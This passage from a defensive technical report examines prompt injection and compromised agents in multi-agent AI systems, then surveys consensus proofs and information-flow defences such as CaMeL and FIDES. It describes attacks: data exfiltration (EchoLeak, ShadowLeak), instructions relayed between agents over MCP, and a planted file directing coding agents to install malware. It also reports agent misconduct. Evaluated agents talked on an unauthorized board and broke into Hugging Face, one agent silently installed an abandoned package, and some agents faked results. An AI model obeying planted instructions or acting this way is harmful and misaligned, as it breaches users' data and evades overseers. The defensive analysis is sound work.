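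2. Copilot had access to the company's other content as well as the email.
3. It followed instructions in text that it had retrieved.
4. It could cause a request to go to an outside address, and the request could carry data.

A company has reason to want the first two features, and many products need some form of the fourth. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said it knew of no case where it had been exploited against customers.

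That report is reassuring only if a theft would have left traces. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes a similar flaw, ShadowLeak, in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, which can read a user's Gmail and browse the web. The request carrying the stolen data came from the provider's servers, so it might not have appeared in the records of the user's browser or company computers. Researchers reported ShadowLeak in June 2025, and the provider fixed it in early August. This flaw, too, is known from research, not from a campaign against real victims.

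EchoLeak also shows how much judgement goes into a severity score. The usual 0-to-10 scale rates how easily an attacker can exploit a flaw and how much harm it can do. Microsoft gave EchoLeak 9.3 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 (high). Neither score measures how often the attack succeeds or how many companies it reached.

### Instructions that cross from one protocol to another

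Copilot and Deep Research were single assistants, but in October 2026 news outlets reported that an independent researcher, Syed Anas Mohiuddin, had got planted instructions to pass from one agent to another at several large organisations. His work concerns the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard released by Anthropic in November 2024 that gives AI applications a common way to connect to tools and data. A program that offers tools through MCP is called an MCP server.

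*Le Model Context Protocol (MCP), utilisé pour les communications entre agents IA* reports that six organisations acknowledged MCP-related vulnerabilities over five months: Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the security company Rapid7, the French government's digital directorate and the US federal government. (The article later gives the number as five.) In each case, an attacker could get one agent in the organisation's network, such as a translation or data-analysis helper with weak filters or none, to pass malicious instructions to others. The next agent trusted the first and carried out the instructions, as agents had done in laboratory relay attacks.

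These attacks often ended with server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to send a request to an internal address that the attacker can't reach directly. At the clinic, a letter might include a link to an X-ray. When the document tool opens the link, the attacker's server redirects it to the clinic's internal billing database. The database responds because the request comes from inside the network.

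The press accounts give severity scores for two products:

| Product | Severity | What went wrong | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases | 8 out of 10 | It followed redirects to internal addresses without checking them | Google added lists of permitted and forbidden addresses |
| A Rapid7 tool (CVE-2026-97228) | 2.7 out of 10 | An MCP-related weakness, which the accounts don't describe further | Rapid7 fixed it in September 2026 |

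Google's toolbox now also rejects an unsafe base address at startup rather than at the first request. Mohiuddin praised this fix and noted that most MCP servers have nothing comparable. The fix works even if the attacker has deceived every agent in the chain, because the toolbox checks where a request is going, regardless of the reason an agent gives for it.

Mohiuddin calls his method "protocol pivoting". The attacker enters through one protocol, exploits a second protocol's trust in the first, and gains abilities that only the second offers. For example, an agent might receive a task through MCP and pass it to another agent through A2A, and the record of who authorised the task can get lost on the way. Markus Vervier of the security company X41 D-Sec, who has also studied attacks on MCP, disagrees that this is a new class of attack. *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды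 через MCP* reports that he considers it essentially a form of prompt injection.

Vervier is right about how the attack begins. A helper agent that follows written instructions normally runs on a large language model, so by the usual definition it has received a prompt injection. The French article tries to distinguish the attack from prompt injection by explaining that the malicious text enters a helper agent and not a large language model. The new name does draw attention to the crossing between protocols, which the French article says nobody monitors, although each protocol guards its own entry point. The underlying problem is the transitive authorization failure that Yang and colleagues describe, and Infobae notes that every agent involved may be doing exactly what its developers intended.

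The dispute matters most for the choice of remedy. Developers have no complete fix for prompt injection, but programmers have known for decades how to prevent a server from calling internal addresses. A company that treats the whole attack as prompt injection might wait for better models and leave open a flaw it could fix quickly.

It is still unclear how much passing an instruction through another agent contributes to an attack's success. According to the Russian account, the receiving agent may follow an instruction from another agent that it might have rejected from the attacker. None of the three press accounts reports a test that sent the same instruction to the same agent both directly and through another agent. Mohiuddin's attacks were demonstrations, so they show that the route existed in these systems but not how often it would work.

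### Flaws that nobody will repair

Google and Rapid7 repaired their products, but other MCP servers no longer have anyone to repair them. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026) reports on research by Glow Labs, which examined records of real sessions with coding agents from several developers. When a user asked for a connection to a service such as GitHub, the agent sometimes installed a server that its developers had abandoned in May 2025. Glow Labs found four serious flaws in these servers. The worst lets a planted instruction run any command on the user's machine, even though the user has approved only web browsing. The maintainers replied that they would not fix the flaws. In one session, the agent looked up the package, read that it was obsolete, and installed it without telling the user.

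Glow Labs studied only sessions in which an agent had installed or suggested an obsolete server. In 98% of them, the agent seems to have remembered the old name from its training data. This figure helps explain why agents make the mistake but doesn't measure how often they make it. The packages had more than 17.3 million downloads after July 2025, so they remain in wide use, although downloads overstate the number of users because one computer can download a package many times. Glow Labs had seen no attacks that exploited the flaws.

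The same caution applies to a larger survey by the security company Ox Security, which analysed 542,207 open-source software components between July and October 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports that prompt injection or tool poisoning, which hides instructions in a tool's description, appeared in 22% of flagged MCP servers. That percentage excludes servers that Ox Security examined but did not flag. If the company had flagged one server in a hundred, the 22% would correspond to about one in 450 of all the servers it examined.

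It also found, more usefully for a buyer, that 67% of the servers ran on the publisher's own computers, so nobody else could check what code they contained. The clinic has the same problem with its rented scheduling agent. Even a thorough red-team exercise would apply only to the version the supplier was running that week.

Some attacks reach real users. Help Net Security's *Enterprises are racing to secure agentic AI deployments* describes a fake package that imitated an email integration and silently copied outgoing messages to an attacker. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reports that Forever Security found, in a customer's download folder, a file of instructions for coding agents to install malware and send out login tokens. The company stopped the attack before it did significant damage and reproduced it with Codex and Claude Code.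 It could not determine how the file got there, but assumes that a compromised website placed it. The reproduction is good evidence that the file works, but the size of the campaign, if there was one, is unknown.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without direction from an outside attacker. SC Media reports that they ran code on 41 of the company's production machines and reached private repositories and credentials. The agents were supposed to work in isolation from each other. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorized message board, and about 700 took part in the attack.

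A design document would have shown 1,200 separate agents with no links between them, so a threat model based on it would have left out messages between agents. An assessor therefore has to look for communication in the running system as well as in its plans. Any place where one agent can write and another can read may serve as a channel. At the clinic, that includes the calendar's free-text field, which the designers meant for remarks such as "needs wheelchair access". El Yagoubi and colleagues' privacy test checks a fixed list of seven channels, so it can't detect messages on any others.

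Investigators also need to check whether the logs are authentic. noze reports that 7% of the transcripts investigators examined were spoofed, so anyone who relied on the transcripts alone could have reached false conclusions about what the agents had done.

The 58% rate (700 of 1,200) isn't directly comparable to the attack success rates in earlier experiments, because the agents read the same board and influenced each other. Their decisions were closer to a single trial with many participants than to 1,200 independent trials. The rate also doesn't measure how often such evaluations go wrong, since researchers studied this event because it ended badly, and the public record has no count of comparable evaluations in which nothing happened.

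The investigation was unusually open. Two employees of METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR states that OpenAI's redactions removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. However, six days is a short time to review 70,000 messages, and OpenAI decided which days counted as part of the incident.

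METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants developers to record such incidents systematically and let outside experts run the models involved. With that access, investigators could repeat an evaluation many times, with and without a shared board, and measure how much the board changed the agents' behaviour.

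## Proofs about group decisions when some agents are compromised

Only a proof, not testing, can show that a compromised agent will never swing the clinic's vote on how urgent a referral is. Computer scientists found a proof for a closely related problem decades before language models existed.

Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, consider a group in which one member has to send a value to all the others. Some members, possibly including the sender, are traitors. A traitor may do anything, including telling different members different things. The honest members follow the agreed procedure exactly but don't know who the traitors are. The procedure has to meet two conditions:

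- *Agreement:* all honest receivers end up with the same value.
- *Validity:* if the sender is honest, they end up with the value it sent.

To hold a vote, every member sends its opinion in this way. All honest members then have the same list of opinions and apply the same rule to it, such as majority. A few traitors can change the result only if the honest members are almost evenly divided.

With unsigned messages, such a procedure exists only if the group has more than three times as many members as traitors (*n* > 3*m* for *n* members and *m* traitors).

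### Why three members cannot tolerate one traitor

Suppose the coordinator has to tell the scheduling agent and the mail agent whether a referral is urgent, and these two can also compare notes. There are three situations to consider:

1. The coordinator is honest and sends "urgent" to both. The mail agent is the traitor and claims to have received "routine". Validity requires the scheduling agent to act on "urgent".
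2. The coordinator is honest and sends "routine" to both. The scheduling agent is the traitor and claims to have received "urgent". Validity requires the mail agent to act on "routine".
3. The coordinator is the traitor. It sends "urgent" to the scheduling agent and "routine" to the mail agent, and each honestly reports what it received.

When the coordinator is the traitor, the scheduling agent sees exactly what it would see if the mail agent were lying, so it has to act on "urgent". For the same reason, the mail agent has to act on "routine". The two honest agents then act on different values, which violates agreement. More messages don't help, because the traitor can keep up the lie.

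Lamport and colleagues warn that informal arguments about such procedures are often wrong, and refer to a rigorous proof in an earlier paper. They also show that approximate agreement, such as on attack times within ten minutes of each other, needs just as many members as exact agreement. The clinic therefore couldn't use fewer agents by having them agree only roughly on a waiting time.

### Four members and seven members

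A fourth member, the records agent, makes it possible to tolerate one traitor. The coordinator sends its value to the other three, each passes on what it received to the other two, and each takes the majority of its three values. If one receiver lies, the honest receivers still have two correct values out of three. If the coordinator lies, all three receivers are honest, so they end up with the same three values and reach the same result. (They use an agreed default if there is no majority.)

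Seven members can tolerate two traitors with one more round. The sender gives its value to the other six, and each receiver passes it on using the procedure for one traitor. If the sender is honest, at least four of the six receivers are too, and their reports arrive intact and form a majority. If the sender is a traitor, only one traitor remains among the other six, so the procedure for one traitor gives all honest members the same list. Sending one value takes 6 + 6·5 + 6·5·4 = 156 messages, compared with nine in a group of four.

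Seven members can't tolerate three traitors, which takes at least ten members. If seven could, three computers could run the seven members between them, with three on one computer and two on each of the others. A single traitorous computer would control at most three members, so the procedure would still work. The three computers could then tolerate one traitor, which is impossible.

### Signatures, deadlines and missing links

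The argument against three members depends on the traitor being able to lie about what another member said. With unforgeable signatures, the mail agent can't fake a "routine" message from the coordinator. If the coordinator signs both values, the other two agents exchange the signed messages, see the contradiction and apply the same default. Lamport and colleagues prove that signatures allow a sender's value to reach the honest members consistently, however many traitors there are.

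Traitors can still win a vote if they are the majority. If four of seven members are traitors, the three honest members will agree on the list of votes, but the traitors will outvote them. Signed messages also need serial numbers, because otherwise a traitor can reuse an old one. At the clinic, a traitor could reuse last month's signed approval to send a complete file.

Both kinds of procedure require members to detect missing messages. To do this, they need a maximum time for producing and delivering a message, and clocks that differ by no more than a known amount. A member that misses the deadline counts as faulty. If the deadline is 30 seconds and an honest language model takes 45, a group of four with one traitor has two faulty members, and the guarantee no longer applies.

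The clinic has four agents, the minimum needed to tolerate one traitor without signatures, but a group of four also needs direct links between all its members, which the clinic's star arrangement lacks. With signatures, the group needs fewer links, but the honest members must still be able to reach each other without going through a traitor. In the star, a compromised coordinator can tell each outer agent something different.

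The proofs also require honest members to follow the procedure exactly, but a language model told to relay messages and count votes may summarise a message or miscount the votes. Ordinary software should therefore do the relaying and counting, and the model should supply only its opinion.

### Agreement on a false value

Suppose again that an attacker has changed the deadline in the case note to 14 weeks. All four agents read it, vote "routine" and count the votes correctly. Agreement and validity both hold, but the patient waits three months. Lamport and colleagues acknowledge that if a faulty input device supplies meaningless data, their procedure ensures only that every processor uses the same data.

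If deceived agents counted as traitors, one false note would make all four faulty, and the theorem would no longer apply. The theorem also doesn't cover actions an agent takes without a vote, such as emailing a file. Covering those requires a proof about where data can flow.

How much protection a vote gives against deception depends on whether the agents are deceived separately or together. If five agents each have a 0.1 probability of being deceived by a letter, independently of each other, the probability that at least three are deceived is

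10·0.1³·0.9² + 5·0.1⁴·0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086, or about 0.9%.

If all five agents are always deceived together, the probability is 10%, and voting doesn't help. Real groups are probably somewhere in between. Suppose that one letter in ten exploits something all the agents share, so it deceives either all of them or none, while each agent's probability of being deceived remains 10%.

| Agents | Deceived independently | One letter in ten affects all alike | Always deceived together |
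|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.9% | 1.8% | 10% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 1.0% | 10% |

A small shared weakness doubles the risk for five agents. With 11 agents, it accounts for almost all of the remaining risk, and adding more agents can't bring the total risk below 1%.

Agents that share a model or a source are more likely to fail together. Buying models from different companies may not prevent this, since one of Lupinacci and colleagues' prompts worked on all 18 models they tested when another agent delivered it. The clinic should therefore send the same letters to all its voting agents and count how often a majority fails. Calculating that figure from each agent's separate failure rate would assume that the agents fail independently, which they may not.

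### Agents that filter each other's answers

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reports that groups of language models can exceed the classical bound, tolerating up to six malicious members out of seven on school mathematics problems. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the study mainly measured how often the group's answer was correct under the attacks it tried, whereas the theorem is about agreement under every possible attack. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, add that the study used only ten hand-picked problems of this kind, and that its method relies on each agent's self-reported confidence, which a malicious agent can misstate by claiming to be certain.

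In Lee and colleagues' own method, each agent scores its neighbours' answers itself. It discards up to *F* answers that score lower than its own, revises its answer using the rest, and repeats the process.

Lee and colleagues prove two properties. First, an agent keeps only answers that it scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent. Second, discarding the other answers never splits the network into parts that can't influence each other. Neither property guarantees that the agents will agree or answer correctly. This is why the method can allow three bad agents out of seven, although seven members can't reach Byzantine agreement if three are traitors.

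The first assumption is that each reliable agent has at most *F* unreliable neighbours. The second is that the network has enough links: for any two groups with no members in common, at least one group must contain an agent with *F* + 1 or more neighbours outside its group. Seven fully connected agents meet the second assumption for *F* = 3, because the smaller group has at most three members and each of them has at least four neighbours outside it.

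The first property also holds less generally than the paper states, because it can fail when the agent scoring the answers is unreliable. Suppose a weak agent gives its own answer a score of 0.2, a traitor's answer 0.3 and every reliable agent's answer 0.5. No answer scores below its own, so the weak agent discards none and keeps the traitor's answer, even though every reliable agent's answer scores higher.

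The main tests used four strong agents, two weak ones and one attacker. On 100 mathematics problems in a fully connected group, the strong agents (GPT-4o-mini) fell from 81% correct to 78% after six rounds, compared with a fall to 50% using the method based on reported confidence. In a test with four GPT-5.6 Sol agents and three attackers, the honest agents fell from 100% to 93%, compared with 10% for the older method, though they would have scored higher without communicating with the others at all.

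These results don't test the theorem closely. The paper counts an agent that gives a wrong answer as unreliable, and the two weak agents and the attacker already make three. The fully connected group was therefore over its limit whenever a strong agent also got a problem wrong, which happened about a fifth of the time at the start. The attack was also mild. The attacker repeated a weak model's answer to an unrelated question, and a plausible wrong answer would be harder to filter out. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only this attack.

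### Taking the median of several judges

In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, Jo and Park (2025) split the work between agents that write answers and agents that judge them. Each judge scores every answer on five criteria. The judges exchange their scores and combine them with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the judges' scores. With a single criterion, this is the ordinary median. The answer with the best combined score wins.

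Jo and Park rely on the known result that the geometric median tolerates bad scores as long as fewer than half are bad. They don't prove a new theorem. They assume signed messages, a known maximum delay, and an honest majority among both writers and judges, and conclude that the median reliably supports choosing the best available answer.

That doesn't follow, because honest judges can disagree. Suppose five honest judges and two traitors score two answers out of 100:

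| Answer | Honest scores | Traitors' scores | Honest median | Median of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 50, 60, 80, 90, 90 | 0, 0 | 80 | 60 |
| Bad | 20, 30, 40, 70, 80 | 100, 100 | 40 | 70 |

The traitors can't push a median outside the range of the honest scores, but here they can make the bad answer win without doing so, even though more than two thirds of the judges are honest. Jo and Park recognise that the method is vulnerable when honest scores vary widely.

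They tested its resistance to traitors on one question, with eight honest judges running on models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o3. The group chose a correct answer with up to six traitorous judges. With seven, it chose the malicious answer even though eight of the 15 judges were honest, so an honest majority was not enough. The paper gives the limit on traitors in two forms, one that allows seven out of 15 and one that allows only six. The result fits only the stricter form. The malicious writer had inserted advertisements and changed numbers at random, which most judges could easily spot.

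### When most of the agents are compromised

In *The Consensus Trap*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) ask whether a group can still reach the correct answer when most of its agents are compromised. They first prove a limit on voting. Suppose three of five agents answer A and two answer B. If the three are honest, a good voting rule should choose A more than half the time. If the three are compromised, the rule receives the same votes and chooses A just as often, although B is now correct. So no rule that sees only the final answers and treats all agents and all answers alike can work well in both cases. Like the proof about three members and one traitor, this one relies on two situations that cannot be told apart with the information available.

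A rule can avoid this limit by giving some agents more weight than others or by taking their reasoning into account. *The Consensus Trap* uses the second approach. The agents take turns writing one shared solution, adding up to 100 tokens per turn, so an honest agent can correct a mistake before the group has an answer. The full method produces several such solutions and votes on their answers.

A second theorem gives a condition for progress. Let *R* be the smallest average improvement that an honest turn makes to the shared text, *D* the largest average damage from a compromised turn, and *ρ* the share of compromised agents. The text improves on average over a full cycle of turns if

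*ρ* < *R* / (*R* + *D*).

With *R* = 0.5 and *D* = 0.2, the limit is about 71%, so a group of five could tolerate three compromised agents. But the theorem applies only when honest turns help and compromised turns do limited damage. A more skilful attacker raises *D*, which lowers the limit. Progress on average also doesn't guarantee a correct final answer.

The researchers measured average changes but not the worst-case values *R* and *D*. On 32 algebra questions with Llama 3.3 70B, honest turns improved the text by an average of 0.352 on the paper's scale and compromised turns worsened it by an average of 0.047, so two honest turns outweighed three compromised ones.

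In the main experiment, which covered five models and six sets of problems, the compromised agents received a private hint that a wrong answer was definitely correct. When they were the majority, taking turns raised accuracy by 25 percentage points on average compared with voting. On a task of tracking seven objects, with three of five agents compromised, Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy rose from 0.8% to 89.1%.

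These agents had been misled but not told to resist correction. A real saboteur could dispute every correction or use its turn to insert a subtle error. Even the misled agents sometimes did more harm through the shared text than through votes. With two of five Qwen2.5-Coder agents compromised, accuracy on algebra questions was 81.2% when the agents voted and 64.1% when they took turns. The clinic would want the method tested against an adaptive attacker before giving its rented scheduling agent a turn.

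### When an attacker can add agents

All these limits depend on knowing who counts as a member. Suppose a group has *h* honest agents and an attacker adds *m* malicious ones. Without signatures, Byzantine agreement requires *h* + *m* > 3*m*, so *m* must be less than *h*/2. Seven honest agents can tolerate three malicious ones, but with four, agreement is no longer guaranteed, and with eight, the attacker wins any majority vote. If registering an agent takes only a name and a network address, an attacker can easily add that many. Signatures don't prevent this, because the attacker can give each new agent its own valid key.

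Yang and colleagues therefore think it is not enough to state what fraction of malicious agents a system can tolerate. They think the system also needs rules for admission and identity that cover agents created by other agents during a task. Jo and Park consider open blockchain networks, but they assume an honest majority without specifying how the system would keep one.

The number of compromised agents can also grow without new agents joining. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that the classical model assumes a fixed, known number of faulty agents, whereas an infection can spread from one agent to the next. The survey concludes that the classical guarantees don't apply to networks of language models. That conclusion is too strong, because the theorem still applies to any vote in which the number of compromised agents stays within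 the bound, although it is difficult to know when that is the case.

The bound is more meaningful if a clinic counts independent parties instead of agents. If the scheduling agent's supplier creates five helpers, they should share one vote, because whoever controls the supplier controls them all. If the same supplier also provides the mail agent, a single break-in produces two traitors, and a group of four can tolerate only one.

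## Proofs about where data and commands can flow

A proof that no letter can make the clinic's agents email a patient's file to a stranger has to trace data and commands from the letter, through every agent in between, to the mail program.

### Noninterference

The standard property for this purpose is noninterference: changing secret or untrusted input must not change what a protected observer or action sees. Suppose a system receives a public input *p* and a secret input *s*, and an outsider sees the output *O*(*p*, *s*). The system keeps the secret if, for every *p* and any two secrets *s* and *s*′,

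*O*(*p*, *s*) = *O*(*p*, *s*′).

If the output is the same whatever the secret is, an outsider who sees it can't learn anything about the secret. The same equation can also describe actions that are protected from untrusted input. If *s* is the text of a referral letter and *O* is the set of emails the clinic sends, the equation means that no letter can change any email. Because a language model may answer the same prompt in different ways, the version for agents requires every possible output to have the same probability under *s* as under *s*′.

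Full noninterference would be too strong for the clinic, because letters must be able to change the calendar. Practical systems therefore enforce weaker properties or allow declared exceptions.

### Labels and the referral letter

Information flow control attaches a label to each piece of data and blocks actions that the labels forbid. A label has a secrecy part, which lists who may read the data, and an integrity part, which records whether the data comes from a trusted source. *SPA* (2026) traces the secrecy part to the Bell–LaPadula security model and the integrity part to the Biba model.

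Data from several sources needs a combined label. In the scheme described by Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, only people who may read all the sources may read the result, and the result is trusted only if every source is. At the clinic, the labels might look like this:

| Data | Trusted | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Receptionist's request | Yes | Clinic, patient, family doctor |
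| Referral letter | No | Clinic, patient, family doctor |
| Patient's file | Yes | Clinic, patient |
| Text based on all three | No | Clinic, patient |

Costa and colleagues give a language model's output the combined label of everything the model read, because nobody can reliably tell which part of its context it used. If the coordinator has all three items in its context, even a message it wrote from the request alone gets the label in the last row.

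A reference monitor, which is ordinary software outside the model, checks the labels before each action. Every action must pass through it, attackers must not be able to alter it, and it should be small enough for people to examine thoroughly. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes access control, by contrast, as a gate that only allows or blocks an agent's use of a tool. The clinic's mail agent is allowed to send mail, so a gate would let the hidden order through. A monitor that tracks labels also checks where the order came from.

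Costa and colleagues give two basic rules. An action with consequences may go ahead only if trusted data alone led to it, and a message may go out only if all its recipients may read its contents. The email with Ms Keller's complete file breaks both rules, because the untrusted letter prompted it and neither the family doctor nor the second address may read the file. If somebody had wrongly marked the letter as trusted, the second rule would still block the email, so it limits what an injection can disclose even though it can't prevent one.

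Now suppose the family doctor has moved and the letter gives the practice's new email address. The receptionist asks the system to send the usual acknowledgement, and the monitor blocks it because the address comes from an untrusted letter. The email is legitimate, but the monitor can't distinguish an honest new address in a letter from a malicious one. A strict reading of the first rule would even block the booking, since the specialty and the deadline also come from the letter.

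The clinic needs exceptions. Declassification lets more people read secret data, and endorsement lets the system treat untrusted data as trusted. The clinic could endorse only the deadline, as a choice between two days, 14 days, six weeks and three months. An attacker who wrote the letter could still pick the wrong option, which conveys two bits of information, but couldn't supply an email address. A receptionist could phone the practice to check the new address, then endorse it by hand.

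### CaMeL: fixing the plan before reading the letter

CaMeL (short for Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, keeps the agent from reading untrusted text while it decides what to do. It builds on a pattern that Simon Willison proposed in 2023, with one model for planning and another for reading. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes the parts. If a single CaMeL agent did all the clinic's work, it would handle the referral as follows:

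1. A planning model reads the receptionist's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. The program opens the letter, extracts the specialty and deadline, books a slot and mails the date to the addresses on file. The planning model never sees the letter.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. When the program needs something from the letter, the interpreter gives the text to a quarantined model. That model has no tools and can only return values, such as "cardiology".
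3. The interpreter stores each value with its capabilities, which record where the value came from and who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tool, the arguments and their capabilities, and allows or denies the call.

The hidden line reaches only the quarantined model, so it can't add a step that attaches the file. It can make that model return "dermatology", and if the program branches, it can influence which branch runs. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* calls the second effect branch steering and does not count it as a violation. The guarantee, called control-flow integrity, is that the agent's tool calls stay within a program determined only by trusted information. It depends on an honest receptionist, accurate tool descriptions and a correct interpreter. Protecting the data also depends on the capabilities and policies.

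According to *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026), that part of the protection has gaps. When a program changes a variable because of a secret, CaMeL marks the variable as secret. If the program skips the change, CaMeL leaves the variable unmarked, although its unchanged value also reveals something about the secret. For example, a variable might start as "send" and change to "don't send" if a patient's file contains no psychiatric diagnosis. If the file does contain one, the variable stays "send" and unmarked, and the email that goes out reveals the diagnosis without quoting the file.

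The second gap is in the software around the interpreter, which retries a program after the policy blocks it. Each run can reveal one bit about a secret through whether the policy blocks it, and CaMeL doesn't track the retries. An attacker who could control the retries could learn a six-digit code, which contains about 20 bits, in roughly 20 runs. An outsider who can only write letters couldn't easily arrange either leak, because the planning model doesn't read the letters. The gaps still matter for a claim of proof, and Garby and colleagues point out that CaMeL has no soundness theorem for its tracking. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that some features of Python, such as variables whose type can change while the program runs, make strong guarantees difficult.

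On AgentDojo, the single-agent injection benchmark, CaMeL was much more secure than limiting the agent's tools in advance, marking untrusted text or repeating the user's request. But Garby and colleagues report that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved the share of the benchmark's banking tasks it completed. Fixing the plan in advance may therefore reduce task completion much less than also controlling where the data goes.

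### FIDES: hiding data from the planner

Costa and colleagues' own system, FIDES, lets the agent plan as it goes. When a tool returns data that would make the conversation untrusted, FIDES puts the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it. If it needs information from the variable, it can ask an isolated model and restrict the answer to a certain form, such as yes or no. The answer's label records that form, so a policy can accept an untrusted yes-or-no answer while rejecting untrusted free text.

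Costa and colleagues show that their label tracking can enforce explicit secrecy, which is weaker than noninterference. Explicit secrecy stops secret data from flowing directly into anything an outsider sees, but an outsider may still learn something from which tools the agent calls. Suppose the clinic sends a standard questionnaire only to patients with a psychiatric history. The questionnaire contains nothing from any file, but receiving it reveals that history. Full noninterference would prevent this by, in effect, banning all publicly visible actions after the agent has read a secret, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive. They assume that the labels are correct and that the users, models, standing instructions and tool descriptions can be trusted.

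FIDES was tested on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table shows how many attacks succeeded and what share of ordinary tasks the agent completed when not under attack.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 152 | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
| Ordinary, with label checks | 0 | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
| FIDES, no checks | 21 | 64% | 50% | 65% | 64% |
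| FIDES, with label checks | 0 | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

Costa and colleagues report that FIDES with label checks completed an average of 50% of tasks across the four areas, compared with 42% for an ordinary agent with the same checks. The unprotected agent averaged 84%, so protection lowered the completion rate by about 34 percentage points. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

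Many of the failures were intended. Several banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the rules prohibit. These tasks resemble the family doctor's request for an appointment, so a low score on them indicates that the clinic would need carefully chosen exceptions.

The zeros leave out three attacks that the benchmark counted as successful against FIDES with checks. Costa and colleagues excluded them after inspection, for example because the policy allowed the Slack messages. More importantly, they marked a data field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. The zeros therefore show that the checks work when the labels match the attacks. A clinic has no list of attacks to base its labels on, and might mark its case notes as trusted because its own agents write them.

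### Why protecting each agent is not enough

Suppose each of the clinic's four agents runs CaMeL separately. The coordinator's program extracts a summary from the letter and inserts it into an order to the mail agent. The coordinator's planning model has not seen the summary, so its plan is safe. But the mail agent treats the coordinator as its user, so its own planning model reads the whole order, including any hidden line that survived in the summary, and may write a program that attaches the file.

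*Can CaMeLs Talk?* calls this boundary laundering. In a demonstration with GPT-5.2, a user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack, and the applicant database contained a malicious instruction. The programs of the orchestrator and the database agent stayed the same, but the notification agent's program gained a step that emailed the data to an outside address.

The paper also proves that this problem is general. It considers systems in which each agent calls the agents below it as tools, and assumes that an agent can call any of its tools, return the result, and use that result in an instruction to another tool. If the agent that reads untrusted data has an agent below it, some request will make it send that agent an instruction based on the data. If it has only an agent above it, it can return the data, and the agent above can call it again with an instruction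 based on the first answer. Either way, untrusted data determines some agent's plan. So a system with at least two agents and one untrusted source can't guarantee control-flow integrity for every request, even if each agent has it individually. The theorem doesn't imply that every request is dangerous, and it wouldn't apply to a clinic that prohibited such instructions.

Multi-CaMeL prohibits them. Each order has two parts, an instruction that the receiving agent's planning model may read and a set of variables that it may not read. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on the output of a tool. The coordinator can tell the mail agent to send the text in variable 1 to the family doctor, but the mail agent's planning model never sees that text. The system's whole plan then depends only on the receptionist's request and other trusted information.

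The team divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents and ran 949 attacks on each of five models. Without CaMeL, an average of 12.9% succeeded. Running CaMeL in each agent lowered this to 0.2%, about nine successes in 4,745 runs, and multi-CaMeL lowered it to zero. GPT-5.5 resisted all the attacks even without CaMeL, so its results provide little evidence about the defence.

On a separate benchmark of 112 professional tasks, using CaMeL in each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the drops were 13.4 and 0.85 points. The planning model has to write code that handles a tool's result before seeing the result, which is probably easier for a stronger model. The researchers also had to add a description of each tool's output format.

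The experiments covered only commands, because the team switched off all policies on data. If a receptionist asked the system to reply "to the address in the letter", a malicious letter could redirect the reply without changing the plan. Multi-CaMeL passes labels between agents so that a policy could stop this, but the clinic would have to write the policy and accept the overhead it adds.

### Permitted handoffs: ControlValve

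ControlValve (Jha et al., ICLR 2026) limits handoffs between agents to those in a graph of permitted handoffs for the task, and adds a rule to each one about when it may happen. Yang et al. cite this line of work as a way to restrict later calls while the system is running.

If a user only wants to see a web page, for example, the graph needs no link to an agent that runs code. The forged error messages in Triedman and colleagues' experiments would then be unable to make the orchestrator hand work to such an agent. This protection holds as long as ordinary software enforces the graph, every handoff passes through that software, and the attacker can't influence the graph.

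The clinic's letter is harder to stop this way, because the coordinator has to call both the records agent and the mail agent for any referral. The hidden instruction can use the same handoffs, so the graph alone may allow it. Following the graph proves only that the right agents worked in a permitted sequence. Protection then depends on the rule for calling the mail agent. Software can enforce with certainty a rule that acknowledgements have no attachments, but a language model probably has to judge whether an instruction suits the task, and an attacker can try to deceive that model too.

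### Maris: checked policies on messages and tools

*Maris* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2025) also checks the contents of messages. Agents must choose from a list of message types, each with named fields such as a patient's first name or phone number, and can't send each other free-form text. A monitor intercepts every message and tool call and translates it into a logical statement. A program called MonPoly then checks whether adding this statement to the log would violate a policy. If it would, Maris can block the action, mask certain fields or just record a warning.

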